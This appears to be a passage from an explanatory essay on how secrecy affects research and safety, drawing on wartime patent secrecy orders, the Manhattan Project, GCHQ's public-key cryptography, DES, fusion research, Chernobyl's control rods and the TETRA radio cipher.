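In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied how these orders affected research during and after the Second World War.

The Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one application in 25. They affected many technologies, including radar, ciphers and synthetic rubber, and in some of these fields more than half of new applications became secret at the height of the war. Inventors could not appeal, and those who talked risked two years in prison. Any one of four government bodies could have an invention made secret by recommending it, but all four had to agree to an early release. Most orders therefore lasted until 30 November 1945, when the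 Patent Office lifted nearly all of them at once. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly for nuclear inventions. Gross left out patents from the atomic bomb project because they stayed secret for much longer.

These orders show how strongly later work depends on access to earlier work. They hid solutions rather than unsolved problems, so they can't show how secrecy affects the chance of a first solution.

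Companies appear to have moved away from fields in which the government often ordered their inventions kept secret. Gross compared companies by the share of their wartime patent applications in a field that had received secrecy orders. A company with all its applications under secrecy was 27 percentage points less likely to file any patent in that field between 1946 and 1950 than a similar company with almost none. The gap was still 25 points in the late 1950s. Among small companies, it was 67 points between 1946 and 1950. Companies that did research for the government under wartime contracts showed no detectable change.

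Some of these companies may have continued the research but stopped applying for patents. Gross doubts this because small companies reacted more strongly, while large companies are usually the ones that switch to trade secrets. This argument is plausible but indirect. The fall in military demand after the war probably doesn't explain why companies left fields such as radar, since the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. That growth also suggests that other companies may have taken up much of the abandoned work, although Gross had no good way to measure the total effect.

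### A lost generation of inventions

Gross measured the effect on other inventors by checking whether later patents cited the secret ones. Patent examiners chose most citations in this period, so a citation means that the later invention was closely related, not necessarily that its inventor had read the earlier patent.

Officials chose more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with public ones would be misleading. Gross instead compared inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time. Because the secrecy orders ended together, an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years, but one from early 1945 for only a few months. If secrecy discouraged later work, secret patents from 1940 should have done worse than those from 1945, relative to public patents of the same age and type.

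The last two columns of the table show how much the chance of at least one citation by 1979 differed between secret patents and patents that officials had reviewed but left public.

| Year of application | Extra wait for a secret patent | Difference in chance of citation, companies and inventors without war contracts | Difference in chance of citation, war contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | −6.5 points | +4.8 points |
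| 1941 | 2.3 years | −3.9 points | −0.2 points |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | −1.7 points | +3.2 points |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | +2.1 points | +0.8 points |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | +0.4 points | +2.4 points |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | +6.4 points | +3.2 points |

For those without war contracts, the difference between 1940 and 1945 is about 13 percentage points, and 12 to 15 in Gross's alternative calculations. This is a substantial loss, since about 86 percent of all their patents received at least one citation. The results for the years in between are noisier, but they generally fit the idea that longer secrecy did more damage.

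The share of reviewed applications that officials made secret rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945, which suggests that they became less selective during the war. The result would be misleading if they had become more selective and made only the best inventions secret by 1945. Gross also tracked new technical words in patent titles and found a similar pattern, although fewer than 100 of the words came from secret patents.

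Gross found no detectable loss of citations for patents held by war contractors, which made up between 60 and 80 percent of the secret patents. He also found none when he analysed all the secret patents together. The loss of 13 points therefore applies to a minority of the secret inventions.

One possible reason is that contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. If this explains the difference, a government can avoid much of the harm from secrecy by letting people inside the trusted group talk to each other. That would be encouraging for the agency with the broken cipher. But many contractors were also large research companies, such as Bell Labs and General Electric, and they had the government as a customer. Gross's data can't separate the effect of sharing from these advantages.

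The timing of the lost citations shows whether secrecy delayed later inventions or prevented them. Gross compared patents from 1945 with patents from 1940 at the same age, among those without war contracts. The 1945 patents were 23 percentage points more likely to be cited by an invention that came three years later, and 19 points more likely after four years. By ten years the gap had shrunk to about 7 points, which was not statistically significant, and by twenty years it had disappeared.

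Gross calls this a "lost generation" of inventions. In the long run, inventors cited the secret patents about as often as other patents, so they had not permanently forgotten the work. But there is no clear sign that the 1940 patents later received extra citations to make up for the missing ones, as they should have if secrecy had only delayed the follow-up inventions.

The Patent Office still issues secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, but much less often. From 2005 to 2015 it issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. Gross cites a 2020 working paper by de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, who used orders under the 1951 law to argue that publishing patents is valuable. Some legal scholars doubt that inventors learn much from patents, because lawyers write them to reveal as little as possible and much of the information is available elsewhere.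 Evidence from the wartime orders can't settle that argument, because those orders stopped inventors from discussing their work at all. They are closer to the restrictions an organisation with a secret problem would need, which have to cover conversations as well as documents.

### Did the orders keep the inventions secret?

The orders seem to have achieved their immediate aim. Gross took 1,143 technical terms that first appeared in the titles of patents from 1940 to 1945, nearly 100 of them in secret patents, and counted how often each appeared in public patents and in the books Google has scanned. If inventors had been talking freely, the terms from secret patents should have started spreading during the war.

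Until 1945, the use of terms from secret patents grew no faster than that of other new terms. Then it jumped in both patents and books, and it stayed higher for at least another ten years. In books, these terms gained about 0.46 uses per million words on other new terms after the war, but only 0.07 during it. Terms from patents that officials had reviewed and left public showed no such increase in books, so the review process alone can't explain the jump.

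The product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont show a similar pattern. About 10 percent of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in its 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents did. By 1949 there was no significant difference. This is evidence that the secrecy orders kept inventions off the market as well as out of print, which helped security but hurt the companies that had paid for the research.

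This silence is impressive because tens of thousands of people must have known at least one of the secrets. At least an inventor and several officials knew about each of the 11,200 applications, and usually a lawyer and an employer did too. Some of them had to keep quiet for five years. But most knew only a small part of what the government was hiding, and they faced prison if they talked during the war. A company that asks outside experts to sign an agreement in peacetime can't count on the same discipline.

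Gross's test also can't show how much of the terms' absence from print was due to the orders. The government classified much of its own research at the same time, which would have kept many of the same terms out of print. Some of the terms were already public. Gross gives "penicillin" as an example of a word from a secret patent, but Alexander Fleming had used it in a scientific paper in 1929. The word probably became more common after the war in large part because ordinary pharmacies began selling the drug.

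The most serious limitation is that the test can detect only public disclosure. The orders were meant to keep technology from enemies, and an enemy laboratory that had stolen a secret design would have had good reason not to publish it.

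## What do secret bomb, cipher and fusion programmes show?

Historians know much more about what spies stole from the atomic bomb project, because confessions and decoded Soviet telegrams later exposed many of the spies. The table compares the project with three other secret programmes.

| Programme | What it hid | From whom | What insiders solved | How the secret got out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | How to build an atomic bomb, and that anyone was trying | Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union | The bomb, by July 1945 | Soviet spies |
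| Britain's GCHQ, 1969–97 | A way to encrypt messages without sharing a key first | Everyone outside GCHQ and allied agencies | The mathematics, by 1974 | Academics rediscovered it in 1976 and 1977 |
| IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA), from 1974 | A powerful attack on ciphers | Foreign governments and other cipher designers | A cipher that resists the attack | Academics rediscovered it around 1990 |
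| Controlled fusion, until 1958 | Attempts to get power by fusing atomic nuclei | Rival governments | No working reactor | Governments published it |

### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944, most of them building and running factories for uranium and plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who directed it, relied on compartmentalisation. In a memoir quoted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), he recalled ensuring that people understood their own part of the work and nothing more. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without his permission.

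Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, insisted on weekly talks at which scientists discussed one another's problems. The laboratory therefore put fairly few limits on what its scientists could tell one another, though it guarded their work closely from outsiders.

Solving the laboratory's hardest problem probably required that arrangement. In 1944 the laboratory found that plutonium from reactors would start reacting too early in a bomb that fired one piece of metal into another. The alternative was implosion, squeezing a ball of plutonium evenly with explosives. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been working on this since 1943 with little support. The mathematician John von Neumann, a visiting consultant, persuaded senior colleagues that it was promising, and the British physicist James Tuck suggested shaping the explosives like lenses to focus the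 blast. People who knew only their own tasks would probably not have put these ideas together.

The laboratory also had to check a safety problem in secret. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether a bomb might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen fuse, setting off a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. The reaction would spread only if fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation. Hans Bethe, who had worked out how stars produce their energy, found that this was extremely unlikely. In a fuller analysis dated August 1946, a year after the first test, Teller and two colleagues concluded that the energy losses always exceeded the gains, but they called further work highly desirable.

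No outsider could check a calculation on which everyone's life depended. The calculation was right, and few outsiders could have done it better than Bethe. But in 1954, physicists at the same laboratory overlooked a reaction in the lithium of a hydrogen bomb, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

### Szilard's complaint

The physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, believed that compartmentalisation was badly delaying the bomb. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), his notes for a meeting with the government's research chief, he listed cases he had seen himself.

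The most important case happened within a single university, Columbia, where Szilard and Enrico Fermi were measuring how uranium splits while Harold Urey was studying how to separate its rare isotope, uranium-235. From the autumn of 1940 the two groups could not talk freely, and neither realised that separated uranium-235 would make a small bomb possible. British physicists who could discuss both subjects worked it out, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

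Szilard also didn't know that Urey's project had a supply of uranium tetrafluoride. A test he finally arranged in 1942 showed that magnesium could turn this compound into pure metal, and he thought the secrecy had wasted a great deal of time and money. He also said that, because of a ban on talking to Teller, it took six months longer for anyone to appreciate how pure the plutonium would have to be.

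Compartmentalisation can also lead experts to give bad advice, a problem that scientists in Chicago called the "question-answer game". Someone outside the laboratory would ask for a safe distance between two reactors, and the scientists would make the most pessimistic assumptions they could and answer ten miles. Szilard wrote that if they had known the whole plan, they would have balanced safety against wasted time and materials and given a very different answer.

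Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that these restrictions had delayed the bomb by 18 months, Leviero reported in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. The Associated Press quoted his best guess that a bomb could have been ready around spring 1944, which is closer to 15 than 18 months before the first test.

Both figures are hard to defend. The longest delay he documented, over the small bomb, lasted less than a year, and the others partly overlapped with it or affected different parts of the work. In his notes he also blamed poor funding before 1942 and bad choices of contractor, which had little to do with secrecy. He was also not a reliable judge of how the project was going. He gave the large plutonium reactors and the main uranium separation plant little better than even odds of working, and both worked. The individual cases are still good evidence, because in each one he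 identified the missing fact and the person who needed it.

Szilard was wrong about the risk of a leak. He wrote that no scientist had ever betrayed a government he worked for in wartime, but by then Klaus Fuchs had been passing British atomic research to the Soviet Union for more than two years.

### The spies

The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Germany and Japan. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history, finds that physicists in both countries heard rumours but no spy from either country infiltrated the project.

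Soviet spies did much better. Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with a British delegation, supplied details of the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, contacted Soviet intelligence separately in November 1944, and his reports helped confirm what Fuchs had sent. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at the laboratory, was a third source. None of them knew about the other two. Los Alamos National Laboratory now counts a fourth, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, whose spying became public only in 2019.

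If Los Alamos averaged 2,000 workers over its two and a quarter wartime years, four spies would mean a leak rate of roughly 0.9 per thousand people per year. That is close to the one in a thousand assumed for the broken cipher and more than three times Grimes's highest estimate. Any unidentified spies would make the rate higher.

The people in charge thought the rate was much lower. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, describes a page of the project's internal history, written in 1944, that concluded prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. An organisation's own belief that it has kept its secrets is weak evidence that it has. Groves also had security officers following Szilard. When they recommended stopping in June 1943, he told them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results", according to OSTI's *Leo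 Szilard*.

The secrecy around fission research was itself revealing. In April 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that British and American papers on fission had suddenly stopped appearing, and warned Stalin in a letter. Seven months earlier, Soviet intelligence had learned of British discussions about a bomb. Under the cipher model's strict rule that any leak ends the race, the project had lost before Groves took charge.

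That rule is too strict, because the Soviet Union still needed years to build its own factories. OSTI estimates that spying brought the first Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months, to August 1949. The United States, which had feared a German bomb, built its own bomb without giving Germany any useful help.

Bringing in the British delegation had raised the chances of both a solution and a leak, since it included both Tuck and Fuchs. Fuchs did valuable work on implosion, which would have been lost if he had been turned away. The worst leaks came from Los Alamos, where Groves had relaxed his rules, which supports his view of the risk. But stricter rules there might well have delayed implosion, the problem that most needed open discussion.

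### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ is Britain's signals intelligence agency. In the 1960s its experts, like everyone else, assumed that two people could not communicate securely unless they already shared a secret key. Delivering those keys was expensive for the armed forces, and cheap radios were about to make the problem much worse.

James Ellis, an engineer at the agency, found a reason to doubt the assumption in a wartime report by Bell Telephone. The report described a receiver who adds noise to a telephone line while somebody speaks. An eavesdropper hears only noise, but the receiver knows what noise was added and can subtract it. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls wondering in bed one night whether ordinary written messages could work the same way, and proving within minutes that they could in theory. His proof, which he wrote up in January 1970, used lookup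 tables far too large to build. To make the idea practical, he needed a calculation that is easy to do but hard to undo without a particular extra fact. He admitted that his number theory was too weak to find one.

Singh (1999) reports in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* that GCHQ's best people then looked for such a calculation for three years without success. Clifford Cocks, a new recruit who had specialised in number theory at Cambridge, heard about the problem about six weeks into the job and solved it in half an hour.

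*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes a cipher in which the receiver picks two prime numbers and publishes only their product. With the primes 3 and 11, the product is 33. To send the number 5, the sender raises it to the 33rd power, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, which is 26. The receiver, who knows the primes, can work out that the 7th power reverses this step. Raising 26 to the 7th power and dividing by 11 leaves a remainder of 5, the original message. An eavesdropper who sees 33 and 26 has to find the primes first, which is easy here but extremely hard when they have hundreds of digits.

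Malcolm Williamson, another young mathematician at GCHQ, tried to prove Cocks wrong and instead found further methods. In the simplest, two people each raise the same public number to a secret power, keep the remainder after dividing by another public number, and exchange the results. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and again keeps the remainder. Both get the same number, which they can use as a key.

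Outside GCHQ, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a version of Williamson's exchange. Ralph Merkle had been working on the same problem independently. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described a method essentially the same as Cocks's, now known as RSA.

Secret and public researchers worked on almost the same problem at different times, which is rare. GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's paper to a practical method, while public researchers took ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's conference paper of June 1976 to RSA.

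One pair of dates can't measure the effect of openness. Researchers in 1976 knew more about hard computations than Ellis had in 1970, and GCHQ might have been just as fast if Cocks had joined earlier. But the comparison fits the evidence from InnoCentive, where problems often went unsolved because nobody in the organisation that posted them knew the right existing method. Cocks's solution also relied on existing knowledge, since the mathematics he used was centuries old.

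### Why GCHQ did not use it

Singh blames slow computers, and they were certainly part of the reason. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976), Williamson estimated that a small computer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. But he also concluded that GCHQ could build a working system with the technology of the day, and that special hardware could make it as fast as a telegraph.

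He was more worried about whether the method was secure. He had come to doubt the whole theory, since he couldn't prove that the key would be hard for an eavesdropper to recover. He knew that outside researchers were publishing relevant work on how hard computations are, but regretted that he lacked the background to understand it. Campbell (1999) observes in *Going to war over prime numbers* that an academic in the same position could have asked the best specialists in the world.

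GCHQ also saw fewer uses for public-key cryptography than outsiders did. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, notes that the British team did not think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Outsiders did because businesses deal with strangers far more often than armies do. Yet signatures turned out to have a military use. Campbell reports that an American designer of systems for checking arms-control treaties first read about them in *Scientific American* and started work at once. By 1986, American monitoring equipment around a Soviet nuclear test site was using RSA.

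GCHQ stayed silent after others had published, and refused Williamson's request to go public and block an American patent. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982 after hearing a rumour, Ellis told him only that "you people did much more with it than we did". The agency told the story in December 1997, shortly after Ellis died. Historians were dissatisfied that it released retyped papers rather than the originals, but Diffie accepts the British claim.

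There is no sign that an enemy ever obtained the secret, but it is hard to find anyone who benefited from keeping it. The main harm was a delay of a few years in a technology that now protects most online commerce, and the delay was that short only because academics rediscovered the technology.

### A hidden attack on ciphers

The strongest case for secrecy comes from work that began at IBM in the early 1970s, when a bank asked the company for a way to encrypt data from cash machines. That work led to the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole method, as Kerckhoffs would have wanted, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen the details.

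In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) explained why his team at IBM had kept an attack secret. The team knew of the attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, it decided not to publish it because the attack worked against many ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

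The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a known way and compares the results. DES mixes each message with the key by flipping every binary digit whose matching key digit is 1. Both messages undergo the same flips, so the difference between them stays the same whatever the key is. DES then scrambles the digits using lookup tables, in which some input differences produce a particular output difference more often than they would by chance. An attacker who follows a likely chain of differences through all the rounds of scrambling can eventually work out parts of the key.

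IBM could not eliminate these patterns, but it could make them rare. For each table, 32 pairs of inputs share any given difference, and the designers allowed at most eight of those pairs to produce the same output difference. The attacker's guess therefore succeeds at most a quarter of the time at each table. The designers also arranged the connections so that a chain would have to pass through an average of at least 1.6 tables per round, or about 19 over 12 rounds. If the tables behave independently, the chance of guessing right at all of them is at most 1 in 275 billion.

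Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered the attack independently in the late 1980s. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, found that breaking full DES this way takes about 140 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith reasonably calls infeasible. Almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker. A version with eight rounds instead of 16 could be broken in two minutes on a personal computer.

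Secrecy worked here because the trusted group already had a solution and could give it to everyone without describing the problem. Banks got a stronger cipher and attackers learned nothing about the method. The agency with the broken cipher can't copy this approach yet because it has no repair to distribute, but it should consider doing so if it finds one.

Even here secrecy did harm, mostly to others. Designers who didn't know about the attack kept building ciphers that were vulnerable to it. After a researcher broke the first version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher, its designers increased the number of rounds from four to eight, but Biham and Shamir's attack broke that version too. The attack also worked against reduced versions of several American and Australian designs. An American intelligence officer might have seen some of these weaknesses as a benefit.

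Secrecy also damaged trust in DES. Many people suspected that the unexplained tables contained a hidden weakness, and the NSA had given them some reason to worry. According to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, the NSA had pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a 56-bit key in about a day. In 1998 campaigners built one for less than $250,000 that did it in under three days. The key length was public, so outsiders identified this weakness almost immediately, and it eventually made DES obsolete.

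The insiders may have missed another weakness. In *Differential and Linear Cryptanalysis*, Schneier describes a second powerful attack that Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993, which needs far fewer messages. DES does not seem to have been designed to resist it particularly well. Outsiders can't be certain that the team didn't know about it, because Coppersmith declined to tell Biham and Shamir whether theirs was the strongest attack the team had found.

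### Controlled fusion

Fusing light atomic nuclei, the process that powers the sun, could provide almost unlimited energy if a reactor could hold gas at tens of millions of degrees for long enough. In the early 1950s, American, British and Soviet scientists were working on such a reactor in secret, partly because it might also make material for bombs.

Secrecy in fusion research protected very little, because nobody had a solution. The American, British and Soviet programmes tried some of the same magnetic designs, and all three found that the hot gas became unstable and escaped. In April 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov surprised a British audience by openly describing his country's work. All three governments displayed their research at a United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958.

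Openness helped most in checking results. Early in 1958 British scientists announced that they had probably achieved fusion in a machine called ZETA, but had to withdraw the claim within months. When Soviet scientists reported in 1968 that their doughnut-shaped machine, the tokamak, had reached about 10 million degrees, Western physicists were understandably doubtful. The Soviet team invited a British group to Moscow to measure the temperature independently.

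The British scientists shone a laser through the gas and worked out the temperature from the scattered light. Hotter electrons move faster and spread the light over a wider range of colours. In 1969 they confirmed the Soviet figure. Princeton soon converted its main machine, which used a rival design, into a tokamak, and laboratories around the world followed. If the programmes had still been secret, American scientists might have spent years longer on designs that performed worse.

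But publishing a hard problem doesn't guarantee a solution. Sixty years after the Geneva conference, no fusion plant was supplying electricity to a grid. By contrast, the US government kept much of laser fusion classified until 1993 because of its connection with hydrogen bombs, yet in 2022 a laser experiment in California became the first to release more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the target holding the fuel.

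### What the cases jointly support

These four programmes are not a fair sample of secret projects. Historians know about the Manhattan Project because it ended in two explosions over cities, and about GCHQ's work partly because academics had made it pointless to hide. If a small agency had struggled with a problem for ten years and given up, its papers might still be secret. Fusion is an exception, since governments disclosed it before it had succeeded. The German and Japanese bomb projects also failed, and became known because both countries lost the war. We can learn little about secrecy from either failure, because both countries put far less money and labour into the work than the United States did.

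The same bias affects estimates of rediscovery. Outsiders took about six years to rediscover Ellis's idea, a little over three to rediscover Cocks's method, and around 15 to find differential cryptanalysis. These times suggest a faster rate than the cipher model's assumption of once a decade. The true rate could be lower, because they leave out any secrets that nobody has rediscovered, or higher, because they leave out anyone who found the same thing and kept quiet, such as a foreign intelligence agency.

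The trusted groups were also unusually strong. By 1944 many of the leading nuclear physicists in the United States and Britain were working on the bomb, so secrecy excluded few capable people. GCHQ and the NSA had a similar advantage in 1970, when very few academics studied ciphers. That advantage shrank as the public field grew, so secrecy can come to exclude more capable people even if the organisation changes nothing. An organisation that hides a problem from a large and active research community loses far more potential help than Groves did.

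Researchers in secret programmes could also use everything published outside, while outside researchers got nothing back. The bomb project started from published work on fission, and Cocks learned his number theory at a university. The success of these programmes therefore can't show how well research would go if everyone worked in secret.

Much like GCHQ between 1970 and 1973, the agency with the broken cipher has able people who have run out of ideas, and it may lack one specialist. GCHQ found its specialist by luck, through a conversation that Groves's rules would have prevented. Cocks's mentor told him about Ellis's problem because it was the most intriguing idea around, and didn't expect him to solve it.

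## What happens when a safety flaw is hidden from people who could have caught it?

A defect in a system already in use is more urgent than GCHQ's unsolved problem, which endangered nobody, because users are at risk until somebody fixes the defect. Information is often withheld from the system's operators, or from independent reviewers who might have noticed what was wrong.

Secrecy can leave a safety flaw in place in two ways. The trusted group may not include anyone able to find the flaw, or it may be able to find it but have reasons not to look or not to act on what it sees. Making the group larger or more skilled solves the first problem but does little for the second, because new members answer to the same bosses and tend to pick up the same assumptions.

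Adding independent reviewers can help more than adding insiders, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each reviewer who looks properly has a separate 10 percent chance of spotting a flaw. Twenty insiders would then have an 88 percent chance of catching it. If there is a 50 percent chance that management considers the matter closed and no insider looks, that falls to 44 percent. Adding 80 more insiders would raise it only to 50 percent, while adding 20 independent reviewers instead would raise it to 93 percent, because they look whether or not the insiders do.

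### Chernobyl's emergency button

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, an operator at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant pressed the button meant to shut down the reactor, and within about ten seconds the reactor was breaking apart.

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design with a core seven metres high. The water that cooled the core also absorbed some of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. Each control rod had a long section that absorbed neutrons strongly and, below it, a graphite section that absorbed fewer neutrons than water does. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, its graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started back down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom of the core and sped up the reaction there, while the absorber entering at the top slowed the reaction in that part of the core. The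 rod moved at 0.4 metres per second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push out the water below it.

Usually this did no harm, because enough rods were already partway in. Operators measured this reserve as an equivalent number of rods. Calculations after the accident showed that pressing the button cut the reaction sharply with a reserve of about 30, but had a weak effect over the first six seconds with 15. With seven, it sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds. Unit 4's reserve just before the accident was about eight.

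The extra heat then turned more water to steam, which absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction sped up further. In one set of calculations, the power reached 31 to 64 times its starting level within 6.5 seconds, depending on small differences in the initial conditions.

These details come from the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7 after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group that wrote it. The group printed a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg alongside its own findings. The group was not certain that the rods started the surge, and thought a falling flow of cooling water had probably contributed. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge that night, objected in *Nuclear Engineering International* that the power had not risen while the flow was falling. Dyatlov had gone to prison over the accident and had a strong motive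 to blame the design, but Shteynberg's commission also found no rise in power before the operator pressed the button.

### Who knew about the rods

Physicists had seen the rod effect in late 1983, while starting up Chernobyl's Unit 4 and a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The institute responsible for the reactor's physics called the effect extremely dangerous. It proposed redesigning the rods and, until that was done, limiting the number that operators could withdraw completely.

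In 1984 the chief designer told every RBMK plant that such a limit would be introduced, but it never was, and nobody explained to the operators why it mattered. The IAEA's advisers found a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The proposed limit was also badly thought out, since it would have allowed the reserve to fall to between three and five rods.

An earlier warning, about a related weakness, spread even less widely. On 30 November 1975 a reactor at the Leningrad plant, the first RBMK in service, shut down after an operator disconnected the wrong generator. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct what followed, mostly from memoirs. The staff hurried to restart the reactor with almost every control rod withdrawn, one region of the core overheated, and a fuel channel burst and released radioactivity.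 The accident showed that power could rise uncontrollably in one part of the core, but it did not reveal the effect of the graphite.

The ministry that built nuclear weapons ran the Leningrad plant, while a different ministry ran most of the others. The weapons ministry investigated its own accident and officially blamed a manufacturing defect. A commission it later set up understood that the design was at fault and asked for work on a faster emergency system, which was still unfinished in 1986. According to Yusov and colleagues, engineers preparing to run the same reactors at Kursk and Chernobyl could not see the inquiry's papers, and a trainee from Chernobyl who was at Leningrad the day after the accident could not read the log. That same day, the Soviet government approved the design of two more reactors for Chernobyl, including Unit 4.

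The accident led to a new rule that operators must shut the reactor down if the reserve fell to 15 rods, but operators weren't told why. Dyatlov wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. The plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, told the Soviet leadership in July 1986 that he hadn't known the reason for the rule and that his staff hadn't known about the similar event at Leningrad. The National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), a translation of notes from the meeting, includes his remarks.

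The Chernobyl operators might have broken the limit on the reactivity margin even if they had known the reason for it. They had already run the reactor below the limit for several hours the day before the accident, and they changed the plan for that night's test as they went along. INSAG-7 still criticised them severely. But people will break a rule more readily if they believe it keeps the power supply smooth than if they know it keeps the emergency shutdown button working.

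### Would an independent review have helped?

The IAEA's advisers judged that a proper independent review would "surely" have exposed the design's defects. That seems right, but it understates what was missing, since insiders had already found the most dangerous defects and thought of the remedies. The authorities announced the main technical changes less than six weeks after the accident.

The Soviet Union had no one with both the knowledge and the power to insist on a fix, and more physicists in the same ministries would not have changed that. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor. The designers had accepted some of the instability to get more energy from each load of fuel. According to the National Security Archive's notes, the plant's director earned double pay for meeting the electricity quota, and other employees' pay also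 depended on output.

The aftermath shows that independent experts can also fail when they depend for their facts on people with a stake in the reactor. At the July meeting, Soviet leaders heard that the rods were defective. But when Soviet scientists presented the accident to foreign experts in Vienna in August, they blamed the operators and left out the rods. INSAG, which had no stake in the reactor, found the account plausible and later admitted that it had not looked for an alternative.

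Other analysts abroad then tried to reproduce the accident from the Soviet figures and found that the power didn't rise fast enough. Something else had to be speeding up the reaction, and some of them suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. Within about a year, outsiders with incomplete data had found a flaw that the operators had never learned about, although the outsiders knew where to look because the reactor had already exploded.

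INSAG-7 moved much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design and the whole Soviet system of nuclear safety. It also noted that the 1986 report would have been different if the Soviet delegation had described the control rods.

### Police radios with a shortened key

Insiders deliberately built the weakness into TETRA, a radio standard that police forces, emergency services and industry use in over 100 countries.

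The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued TETRA in the 1990s with a family of secret encryption algorithms, all of which take an 80-bit key. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, reports that a Philips subsidiary designed one of them, TEA1, for an ETSI expert group in 1996 and 1997, and that only other members of the group evaluated it.

TEA1 reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it, so an attacker has about 4.3 billion possibilities to try instead of more than a trillion trillion. Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* describes a demonstration in which an ordinary laptop found the key in about a minute. At that speed, trying every 80-bit key would take more than 500 million years. Someone with the key could listen to the traffic and, on industrial networks, send false commands to machinery.

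One of TEA1's developers told Crypto Museum that the algorithm needed the shorter key to get approval for export, and that anyone with the specification could see that the key was shortened. The reviewers did their job, but they were checking the algorithm against a specification that included the weakness, so adding more reviewers would not have changed the result. The people who might have objected were customers who thought they were buying 80 bits of protection, and academics who could have warned them.

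About 25 years passed before an outsider found the flaw. Midnight Blue, a small Dutch security company, used a grant from a non-profit foundation to extract the algorithms from a radio. The company needed the grant, which fits Park and Park's model of who searches closed systems. Nobody knows how many intelligence agencies had already found the flaw.

The company told the Dutch government's cyber security centre in December 2021 and published its findings in July 2023. The confidential preparation in between was a form of embargo.

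ETSI denied that the short key was a backdoor and said 32 bits had been adequate in the late 1990s. The researchers replied by breaking TEA1 on a laptop from 1998, Crypto Museum reports. Cryptographers don't all call it a backdoor. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* calls the question debatable, though it describes TEA1 as intentionally weakened and notes parallels in two related algorithms, TEA4 and TEA7. The misleading stated key length matters more to a customer than the label does.

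ETSI had also meant to keep the three newer algorithms it had developed secret. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called the whole idea of secret encryption algorithms "crazy" in an interview with Zetter (*Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms*). That autumn, ETSI's members voted to publish all seven algorithms, old and new (Zetter, *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms*). In its announcement, ETSI (2023) accepted that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before equipment is in wide use, and invited academics to examine the algorithms.

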